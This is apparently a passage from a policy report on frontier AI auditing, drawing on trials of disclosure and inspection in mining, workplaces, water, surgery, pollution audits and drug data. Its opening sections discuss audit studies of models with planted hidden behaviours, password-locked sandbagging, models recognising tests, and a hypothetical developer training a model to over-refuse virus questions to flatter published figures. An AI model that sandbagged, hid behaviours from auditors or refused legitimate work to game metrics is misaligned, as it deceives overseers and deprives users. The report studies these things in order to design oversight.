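These experiments probably understate what a black-box auditor can do. The probes in the lie-detection task used only a compressed count of the words in each question and reply, with no follow-up questions. A person with an encyclopedia could have caught most of the lies about cities from the text alone. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources.

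*AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the auditor could investigate more freely. The benchmark consists of 56 language models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviour. The researchers gave an AI agent different sets of tools to investigate the models and compared how often it succeeded with each set.

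White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other AI models to write varied questions for the audited model. This counts against the strongest reading of Casper and colleagues' title. But the agent may have been better at asking questions than at interpreting activations, in which case a skilled human team might get more out of white-box access. Goyal and colleagues cite another comparison, in which white-box deception detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

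The agent's success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. A planted fault may therefore be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

Most of these tests reward auditors for finding faults, but an auditor also has to recognise a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team prepared models and another tried to identify those that were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability on a test. Some of the models were harmless, so a team that suspected every model would do badly. The earlier game by Marks and colleagues had no such check. The team preparing the models also had to show that each sandbagging model had kept its ability, by demonstrating that it scored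 at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given a password.

False alarms matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 2 per cent of the honest replies. The auditor would have about 209 flagged replies, of which only nine were lies. A regulator could use that list to decide what to investigate, but the list alone would hardly justify fining a company.

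### Deeper access without a copy of the model

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors white-box access while reducing the risk of leaks. A developer can let auditors run white-box tests through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. It can also give them a mock model and mock data to develop a test with, then run the finished test on the real model and data.

Auditors can work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors to work on site at nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit those employees.

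Some of these safeguards are not ready for routine use. An API that gives auditors enough freedom may also let them reconstruct part of the model, and researchers are still working on how to prevent that. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's design, and that some tools for protecting secrets are still too slow or awkward for very large models. Even so, they think the risks of their middle level of access are small enough for developers to accept today.

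### Real developers and untested kinds of access

Goyal and colleagues used language models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A more capable model might conceal a fault better, or recognise more often that it is being tested. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

Most of the experiments concern access to the model, while Illinois's auditors will have a right to "materials", which may or may not include the model's activations. None of these studies measures how much an auditor gains from reading internal test reports or interviewing staff. Casper and colleagues give sensible reasons to expect a benefit, such as learning which tests the developer has already run, but do not estimate its size. Goyal and colleagues say others could extend their method to documents and logs.

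The experiments also leave out the developer's response to an audit. A real company can delay, interpret a request narrowly, or show auditors a different version of the model from the one it releases. It might also behave better because it expects an inspection. A legislature could know very accurately how likely an auditor is to find a planted fault and still not know whether expecting an audit makes a company test its models more thoroughly.

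## Trials and natural experiments with published safety data in other industries

Governments have required mines, hospitals, water suppliers and factories to publish safety data for decades, so those industries offer direct evidence on whether publication changes behaviour. Researchers can seldom choose at random which companies must publish, so they usually compare companies covered by a new rule with similar companies that aren't, before and after it takes effect. If the two groups followed the same trend before the rule, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to it.

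### Publicity for what inspectors found

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Mine owners that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must list their serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, an American company must also file a separate notice within four business days.

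The federal mine safety agency had already been publishing these citations on its website since 2000, usually within a day of the inspection, but few people visited the site, and working out one company's record across all its mines took some effort. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. After the rule took effect, the first group received about 11 per cent fewer citations per hour of inspection and had 13 per cent fewer injuries. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which cost their owners about 0.9 per cent of revenue. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), reports effects in the same directions.

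Some of the pressure seems to have come from investors. Companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.41 per cent after they filed an imminent-danger notice. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially those that promise socially responsible investment.

The study's main weakness is that a disaster prompted the law, so public anger might have pushed listed companies to improve anyway. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups of mines had followed similar trends since 2000. The groups had also responded similarly to a 2006 mining law that followed earlier fatal accidents and covered every mine. These checks make public anger a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

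The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began publicising violations more systematically in 2009. It told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Some regions had already been doing this. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. When OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, the local paper ran the story the same day.

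OSHA would normally publicise a fine of $41,000 but not one of $39,000, although the two employers are probably much alike. Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to study how publicity about one workplace affected others nearby. After a press release, workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations. Duke's Sanford School, where Johnson works, reports smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away. Serious accidents also became less common.

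Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. This figure depends on other research into how much an inspection improves the workplace inspected, which the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) gives as 48 per cent fewer violations at later inspections. The comparison seems to leave out any effect an inspection has on other workplaces. The estimate is also sensitive to how Johnson makes the comparison, as his 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gave a conservative figure of at least 40 inspections. Press releases could not replace inspections, because OSHA has nothing to announce until an inspector has visited.

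The improvement appeared only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson thinks employers feared that workers would use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Customers can react too, as Starbucks did when it dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

### Water reports and customers who cannot switch

In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on water quality, including any violations of federal standards, even though most American households have only one supplier. The first reports covered 1998. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a local newspaper.

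*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, comparing those that had to mail a water quality report with smaller ones that did not. Mailing reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Their later summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, put the fall in the more serious health violations at 40 to 57 per cent. Larger suppliers may differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as having more money for treatment equipment, and one state's experience may not apply elsewhere.

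In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) examined 46,900 suppliers across the country. They paired suppliers that had to publish a report with similar ones, serving 500 people or fewer, that only had to provide it on request. Publication cut health-based violations by about 0.039 per supplier per year, from an average of 0.119, a fall of 33 per cent. The effect lasted for all four years they studied.

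The percentage is similar to the one from Massachusetts, but the two studies' explanations for it differ. In Massachusetts, suppliers that mailed their reports did better than suppliers that only had to make theirs available. Nationally, mailing reports had no reliable effect beyond that of publishing them. The national result also weakened when Baker and colleagues looked only at suppliers serving fewer than 10,000 people. With their preferred adjustment for size, they could no longer detect an effect.

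They also changed their minds about the cause. Bennear and Olmstead had thought political pressure was the most likely explanation, because suppliers already reported violations to the state and so learned nothing new by telling customers. The national study found no consistent differences in suppliers' responses by customers' income, education or politics. Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that preparing the reports led suppliers to improve how they worked, but they had no data on suppliers' internal practices to test this.

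Water suppliers take many of the samples that reveal their own violations, and earlier research in Massachusetts found that some sampled strategically to avoid recording one. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because they would have needed paper records for each supplier. Some violations that suppliers report are also missing from the federal database. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on 76 per cent of health-based violations and only 16 per cent of failures to monitor or report.

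Baker and colleagues did test for another kind of gaming. Extra disinfectant kills microbes but can leave by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could reduce microbial violations while increasing by-product violations. They found no sign of this, but by-product violations were so rare that the researchers might have missed it.

### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses.

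Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients. Eighty have a 2 per cent risk of dying and twenty have a 15 per cent risk, but the state's data do not distinguish the groups. The surgeon's expected death rate is 4.6 per cent. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, the expected rate falls to 3.4 per cent, although no patient has received better care. Those ten may go without an operation they needed.

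Early studies found that deaths after bypass surgery fell once New York published its death rates. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found a similar result when they looked only at patients who had the operation. They then studied all elderly Medicare patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, so as to include those whom surgeons might have turned away. Hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients arrive. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

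Heart attack patients' chance of having a bypass in the two states rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1 per cent. All the extra operations went to healthier patients, defined as those not in hospital during the previous year. Among sicker patients, the chance of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from a base of 9.4 per cent, and the chance of another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5 per cent. Deaths among sicker patients rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

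Hospital spending also rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients and society worse off. In a survey they cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had made them accept only healthier candidates for a bypass.

The study covers at most four years after publication began, so it would miss slower benefits, such as poor surgeons leaving the field. Publication also helped in one respect, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care. Dranove and colleagues suggest measuring results for everyone with a given illness, not just those who had a given operation. Surgeons would then be much less able to improve their figures by choosing patients.

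### Figures that companies report about themselves

The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars. State inspectors supply part of the rating, but the homes report some of the data on residents' health. In *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (2020), Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry compared the homes' reports of falls that caused major injuries with the hospital bills for the same residents. The homes had reported fewer than six in ten of these falls. A family reading the published figures could therefore have mistaken a home that concealed accidents for one that prevented them. The study did not compare reporting before and after the ratings were published, so it cannot establish whether the ratings made reporting worse.

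Factories have reported their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, since the late 1980s. They are allowed to estimate the amounts instead of measuring them. Reported releases fell substantially, and supporters of disclosure often cite this as a success. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, the readings did not fall as much as the reported releases.

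They also used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers (1 is much more common than 9). The factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the expected pattern, which suggests that some were inaccurate. Neither test proves that a particular factory lied, because air monitors also pick up pollution from cars and other sources, and careless estimates can fail to fit Benford's law just as dishonest ones can.

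### Restaurant grades and a result that did not hold

Restaurant hygiene grades used to be one of the best-known successes of disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie compared the county with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) and found that grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. Johnson cites their paper as earlier evidence on disclosure, as do Christensen and colleagues.

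Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with better data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. Illness also fell similarly in other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading rules. After accounting for these problems, they found no convincing evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

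A comparison group is useful only if no unrelated event affects one group more than the other. Christensen and colleagues tested for this, and Baker and colleagues looked for apparent effects in years before the water rule existed and found none. Jin and Leslie's result stood for sixteen years before the re-analysis, so even a careful favourable study deserves some caution until others have repeated it.

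### What separated success from failure

The rules differed in who produced the published information and who could respond to it.

| Published information | Who produced it | Who could respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine citations | Federal inspectors | Investors | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Workplace violations | Federal inspectors | Workers and customers | Fewer violations and serious accidents at nearby workplaces |
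| Water violations | Mostly the suppliers' own samples | Households with one supplier | Fewer recorded violations |
| Deaths after bypass surgery | Hospitals | Patients and their doctors | Lower death rate after surgery, but worse health for sicker heart patients |
| Nursing-home injuries | The homes | Families | Many injuries left out |
| Toxic releases | The factories | Neighbours and campaigners | Reported falls that monitors did not always confirm |
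| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Diners | No convincing effect on illness |

The evidence most strongly supports using data that the company does not produce itself. Inspectors wrote the mine citations and workplace violations, and both studies found fewer injuries or serious accidents as well as better compliance. The clearest examples of misleading figures come from nursing homes and factories that reported on themselves. But restaurant grades also came from inspectors, so independent data do not guarantee that publication will improve safety.

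Companies also need to report comparable measures so that readers can tell good companies from bad ones. Mine safety data are comparable in this way because federal inspectors apply the same rules to every mine. But surgeons' death rates looked comparable after adjustment and still favored surgeons who avoided difficult patients. A measure therefore also has to be hard to improve without making people safer, which is a practical implication of what economists call the multitask problem.

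Customers' freedom to choose seems less important than theory suggests. Restaurant grades had no convincing effect on illness even though diners can easily eat elsewhere, while water suppliers apparently improved even though their customers couldn't switch. Somebody still needs to be able to penalize a bad record, as investors could with mine owners and unions with employers. Baker and colleagues cite a study of Indian pulp and paper makers in which large plants reduced pollution after a rating scheme began, especially in richer areas, where residents may have had more influence.

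Visible penalties probably help as well. OSHA's press releases named the employer, described the hazards and stated the fine. A former head of the agency said company lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than the fine. Because every release publicized a penalty, Johnson's study cannot show how well publicity would work without one.

### How far frontier AI meets these conditions

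Frontier AI laws are weakest at providing independent data. Developers write their own transparency reports, much as factories estimate their own toxic releases. If factories and nursing homes are a guide, developers' published results may improve faster than their models' safety. To publish something like the citations that mine inspectors issue, a state would first need inspectors with a right of access.

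Measures of AI safety are also hard to compare. Suppose one developer reports that attackers got past its safeguards in 4 per cent of attempts, and another reports 9 per cent. The second developer may have hired better attackers. A regulator could require both to use the same test, but developers would train their models to pass it, and it might be too easy for new models within a year. The regulator could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but readers would then have more trouble telling whether a score had changed because of the model or the test.

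A developer could also behave like the surgeons. If the law made it publish how often its model gave dangerous answers about biology, it could train the model to refuse most questions about viruses. The published rate would improve, but students and vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool. Applying Dranove and colleagues' remedy would probably mean publishing the refusal rate for legitimate questions too, so that readers could see whether the model had become less useful. It would probably also mean covering every model the developer uses, including internal ones, because the developer could otherwise keep its riskiest model out of the figures.

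Skilled AI researchers could punish a company for a bad safety record by leaving. They are scarce, and a developer that loses several of them to a rival may suffer more than an employer facing a union. Johnson cites earlier research in which workers who learned about the hazards of their jobs wanted higher pay and were more likely to quit. Those workers were protecting their own health, whereas an AI researcher who quits over a catastrophic risk gives up a salary and is in as much danger as before.

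Investors may exert stronger pressure. If a safety notice reduced the value of a $500 billion company by 0.41 per cent, as imminent-danger notices did for mine owners on average, its owners would lose about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The effect could be much smaller for a company that earns most of its money from other products, and a privately held company has no daily share price. Still, the mining study suggests that legislators could achieve something with little effort by putting safety results in documents that investors already read, even if the same results are on a website.

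The state frontier laws make little use of naming companies, because the states will anonymise their public summaries of incidents. An attorney general who fined a developer for a misleading safety statement could still announce the fine, much as OSHA does. Illinois's published audit summaries will come closer to naming, because each will be about a particular company.

The 73 per cent fall that Johnson found may not occur in frontier AI, which has so few companies. He measured the effect on many nearby workplaces that had little reason to expect an inspection, since OSHA and its state counterparts visited fewer than 1 per cent of the workplaces they covered in 2016. An announcement about one AI company would reach nearly all its rivals, but they already watch each other closely and might learn less from it.

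Catastrophes are so rare that it is also hard to find out whether a publication rule works. In Baker and colleagues' data, 6.9 per cent of annual supplier records contained a health violation, or roughly 3,200 suppliers in a typical year. By contrast, if each of ten AI developers had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, we would expect one catastrophe every ten years. A rule that halved the risk would make it one every twenty, and nobody could tell those rates apart within a decade.

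Regulators would have to judge a rule by events more frequent than catastrophes, such as thefts of model weights, failures of safeguards, or models evading monitoring. Christensen and colleagues could check that injuries fell along with citations, and Dranove and colleagues could follow heart patients for a year to see whether the published death rates were misleading. Researchers may be able to make a similar check for frequent misuse, such as AI-assisted fraud. For catastrophic risks, they would have to assume that fewer small failures mean a lower chance of disaster.

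## Trials and natural experiments with inspection and access rights in other industries

The mine citations and workplace press releases that improved safety resulted from inspections. Other studies measure the effect of giving outsiders access, whether or not their findings are published. Several of these studies give stronger evidence of cause and effect than most research on publication, because a regulator chose at random whom to inspect or audit.

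### Auditors

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for filing inaccurate reports.

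Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test new audit rules at about half of 473 plants for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

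The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the rechecks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors tended to report readings slightly below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The table shows the share of particulate readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

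| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform reduced these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants covered by the reform, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

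Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in wastewater, though the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases where it exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

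The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it at every reformed plant at once. Two years may be too short to show whether auditors would eventually find ways to collude with the colleges.

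Applying the reform to AI would be harder, because the rechecks relied on two teams getting similar numbers from the same chimney, whereas the result of an AI test depends heavily on the tester's skill. A state that paid AI auditors for agreeing with a recheck might discourage them from trying tests nobody else had thought of.

Random assignment may also fail if auditors can sell other services to the organisations they check. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies Chinese cities where outside firms, which the cities did not choose, run the air-monitoring stations. Pollution readings fell around the time a city signed a contract with its assigned firm for related work. Cleaner air could explain part of that fall, but the pattern fits cities buying better readings. In Illinois, developers will choose their own auditors, but the state bans financial interests between the two, and that ban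 may cover such contracts.

### Regulators

The United States has a permanent inspector of financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002. It must inspect every auditor of an SEC-registered company, including auditors abroad, but some foreign governments have refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) used these refusals to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not.

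The auditors open to inspection did better work. They were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways that affect auditing, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied the same auditors' work for clients not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. A first inspection improved that work beyond what the threat of inspection had already achieved. A state that inspected AI auditors might see a similar benefit, since a few audit firms would probably serve most developers.

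#### Workplace inspections by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace regulator selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that had not been selected. Inspected employers had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent) and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firm survival.

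The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of relying on employers' injury logs. Levine (2012) explained to Congress that inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even when the workplace has become safer. When federal officials fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturers more than doubled. An AI regulator should expect a similar effect, so a rise in reported incidents after its first inspections could reflect better records.

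Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but the Department of Labor rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate in a review. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its names, so they found a comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected employers to visit.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to select workplaces for inspection from 13,251 with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funded the study, reports that in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, workplaces selected for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries that kept people off work over four years than those not selected. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual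 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates a larger effect for the same programme, with 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per inspection. The lottery result probably understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected during the four years, while 24 per cent of those not selected in a given year were inspected within the next three years.

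Arnold Ventures estimates that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries, adjusting only for the selected workplaces that inspectors never visited. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so the two estimates of injuries prevented imply a cost of roughly $1,400 to $4,250 per serious injury prevented. Even the higher cost looks like good value.

#### More inspections in Gujarat

While the auditor trial was under way, the Gujarat regulator also tested whether inspecting plants more often would reduce pollution, in a trial of 960 plants (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate through randomly assigned extra visits increased compliance only slightly.

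An earlier draft of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* found that plants in the trial were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to catch a plant emitting at least five times the legal limit, or to impose a costly penalty.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator still had poor information about plants, so better monitoring would have helped it choose. Johnson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about American workplaces, where better targeting could have prevented up to twice as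 many injuries.

The size of the gain from targeting is less certain than the trial's results because it comes from a model of how the regulator behaves. Still, the trial gives reason not to judge an AI regulator by how many inspections it carries out, since one visit that finds a concealed test result may do more for safety than a hundred that find missing paperwork.

#### Days when nobody measures

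American air monitors provide evidence on the timing of checks. Some run every day, but others run on a predictable schedule, typically once every three, six or twelve days (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025). A factory manager or city official can look up the next date.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days in places that monitored once every six days. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The gap came from a short-term drop in pollution on monitored days, and was most noticeable when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to arrange the improvement.

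The average gap was small, at 1.6 per cent according to Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute*, but it was larger in some areas with many mines or paper and lumber mills. The American Economic Association also links the worst areas to mining and wood products. The study cannot identify which factories cut back, and satellites measure particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere, not just in the air people breathe. Still, it is hard to think of a natural reason for the air to improve every sixth day.

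An organisation under scrutiny may also control the instruments that monitor it. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a test for whether local governments shut down their air quality monitors when they expect high pollution. A similar test for AI could compare gaps in a developer's records with the dates of its riskiest training runs.

An evaluator who examines an AI model only before launch also works to a timetable the developer knows. The developer could assign its best staff to safeguards for those weeks and then move them to other work. It could also use the model internally for months before the evaluator arrived. Continuous access to the developer's monitoring logs would make both practices easier to notice.

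### Researchers and the public

Drug companies give regulators a clinical study report for each trial, which can run to thousands of pages, while a journal article about the same trial may be only ten. For years the European Medicines Agency (EMA) kept these reports confidential. Two Danish researchers asked for the reports on two anti-obesity drugs in 2007 and received them only after more than three years and a complaint to the European Ombudsman. The agency then adopted a more open policy.

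The best-known use of such access concerns Tamiflu, an influenza drug that governments stockpiled against a pandemic. Roche, the manufacturer, paid for a 2003 analysis of ten trials that provided much of the case for the drug. The analysis concluded that Tamiflu reduced complications and hospital admissions, but only two of the ten trials had been published in full in journals. Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, obtained parts of the study reports from the EMA in 2011 and fuller versions from Roche in 2013.

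Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published the resulting review in 2014. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and made nausea and vomiting more common. They found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. In an earlier article, members of the team had compared the two most cited journal papers on Tamiflu treatment with the study reports for the same trials. One paper did not mention serious adverse events and the other said the drug had caused none, but the study reports listed ten patients with such events, three of them possibly related to the drug.

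Experts still disagree about Tamiflu. In 2015, Dobson and colleagues analysed Roche's data on individual patients and found that among people with confirmed influenza, 0.6 per cent of those on the drug went to hospital, against 1.7 per cent of those on a placebo. Roche helped fund the analysis. Outsiders could now argue over the full evidence, which they could not have done from the journal articles alone.

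The Tamiflu case also shows what can happen when only a regulator has access. The US Food and Drug Administration had examined the trial data years earlier and approved a label stating that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Other public bodies kept recommending it for that purpose. An AI regulator could similarly reach a sound conclusion about a model without changing what hospitals or schools believe about it.

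#### Freedom-of-information laws

Freedom-of-information laws give everyone a right to request government records. *Sunshine as disinfectant* (Cordis and Warren, 2014) compares the number of state and local officials convicted of corruption before and after American states replaced a weak law with a strong one.

A stronger law can raise the number of convictions by helping journalists and prosecutors catch corrupt officials, but it can also lower the number by deterring others. Cordis and Warren found that convictions roughly doubled after a state strengthened its law, then declined over the following years. They interpret the decline as a fall of about 20 per cent in corruption itself. The changes were larger in states with more intensive media coverage, where more people were presumably making requests.

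That estimate relies on timing to separate deterrence from detection. A state might also strengthen its law after a scandal, when prosecutors are already pursuing more cases. Even so, the study is a reason to be patient with a new access right, because detected violations could rise before any improvement in behaviour.

#### Access to social media data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of access to data held by private companies, whereas freedom-of-information laws apply to governments. Vetted researchers can request internal data, and the article also covers publicly accessible data, such as public posts and their view counts. To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure.

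The EU adopted the act in October 2022, but researchers could not apply for platforms' internal data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A platform can still ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if handing them over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

Platforms have also obstructed access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers to collect the data themselves. By the time of the fine, the right to public data had applied to the largest platforms for more than two years.

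So far, Article 40 offers better evidence about the obstacles to access than about whether access makes platforms safer. An equivalent right for AI researchers would need deadlines and penalties from the start, because a model can go out of use in less time than the EU took to write the rules for Article 40.

### Reading rooms for hazardous information

Some information is useful both to the people at risk and to attackers. The US Clean Air Act requires plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to estimate how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in the worst case, and how many people live within that distance. Officials planned to publish these estimates online, but security agencies warned that a searchable national list would help terrorists choose targets.

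Congress restricted access in 1999, and a rule the following year created at least 50 reading rooms around the country. A visitor can read the scenarios on paper and take notes, but cannot photocopy them or take them away. Anyone can see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, wherever they are. Visitors who prove where they live or work can also see the scenarios for all the plants that could affect that area.

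The monthly limit makes it hard to compile a national list. The original scheme covered about 15,000 plants, so one person reading ten plants' files a month would need 125 years to cover them all, while a resident worried about a nearby refinery needs only one visit. The restriction fits the danger unusually well, although there seems to be little research on whether the rooms have made plants safer or hindered attackers.

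A state could offer something similar for AI safety reports. Members of the public could read a developer's full account of how it tested its safeguards, including the passages the company had redacted, but could not post it online. That would be more generous in one respect than the Illinois law, which lets developers restrict note-taking even by their auditors.

Reading rooms would not suit every document. Limiting how much each visitor can read works for chemical plants because an attacker gains most from comparing thousands of them. With a biological-weapons test of an AI model, one page of the model's best answers could be enough to help an attacker, and a visitor could memorise it. Such pages would have to stay with people who have security clearances, while the reading room could hold the scores, the test method and the reasons for releasing the model.

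### What made access work

Paying auditors from a central fund has the strongest support, but only in combination with random assignment and rechecks. A higher fee alone would probably have changed little in Gujarat, because auditors could have taken the extra money and still invented readings. The researchers roughly estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, mostly from lower pollution, but they warn that this estimate depends on strong assumptions.

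Information also has to reach someone who can act on it. The two Gujarat trials involved the same regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. More accurate audits exposed those plants to punishment, and they cut their pollution. The extra inspections mostly found violations that the regulator did not punish severely. Researchers cannot impose penalties, so the Tamiflu reviewers could influence policy only by persuading the governments and doctors who bought or prescribed the drug.

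The air-monitoring evidence suggests that inspectors need to come at unpredictable times, but the Gujarat inspections suggest that they should visit the sites they suspect most rather than choose at random. An AI regulator could do both by making unannounced visits and concentrating on the most capable models. There are so few frontier developers that it could visit all of them, so it would mainly have to choose which models, test records and internal uses to examine.

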